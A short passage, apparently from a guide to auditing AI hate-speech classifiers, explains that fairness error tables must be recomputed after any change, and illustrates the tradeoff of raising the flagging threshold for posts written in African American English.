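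The auditor has to recalculate the whole table after any change to the model, prompt or cutoff. For example, requiring a higher score before labelling posts in African American English as hate would reduce wrongful flags, but it would probably also miss more attacks written in that dialect, including some aimed at its own speakers.
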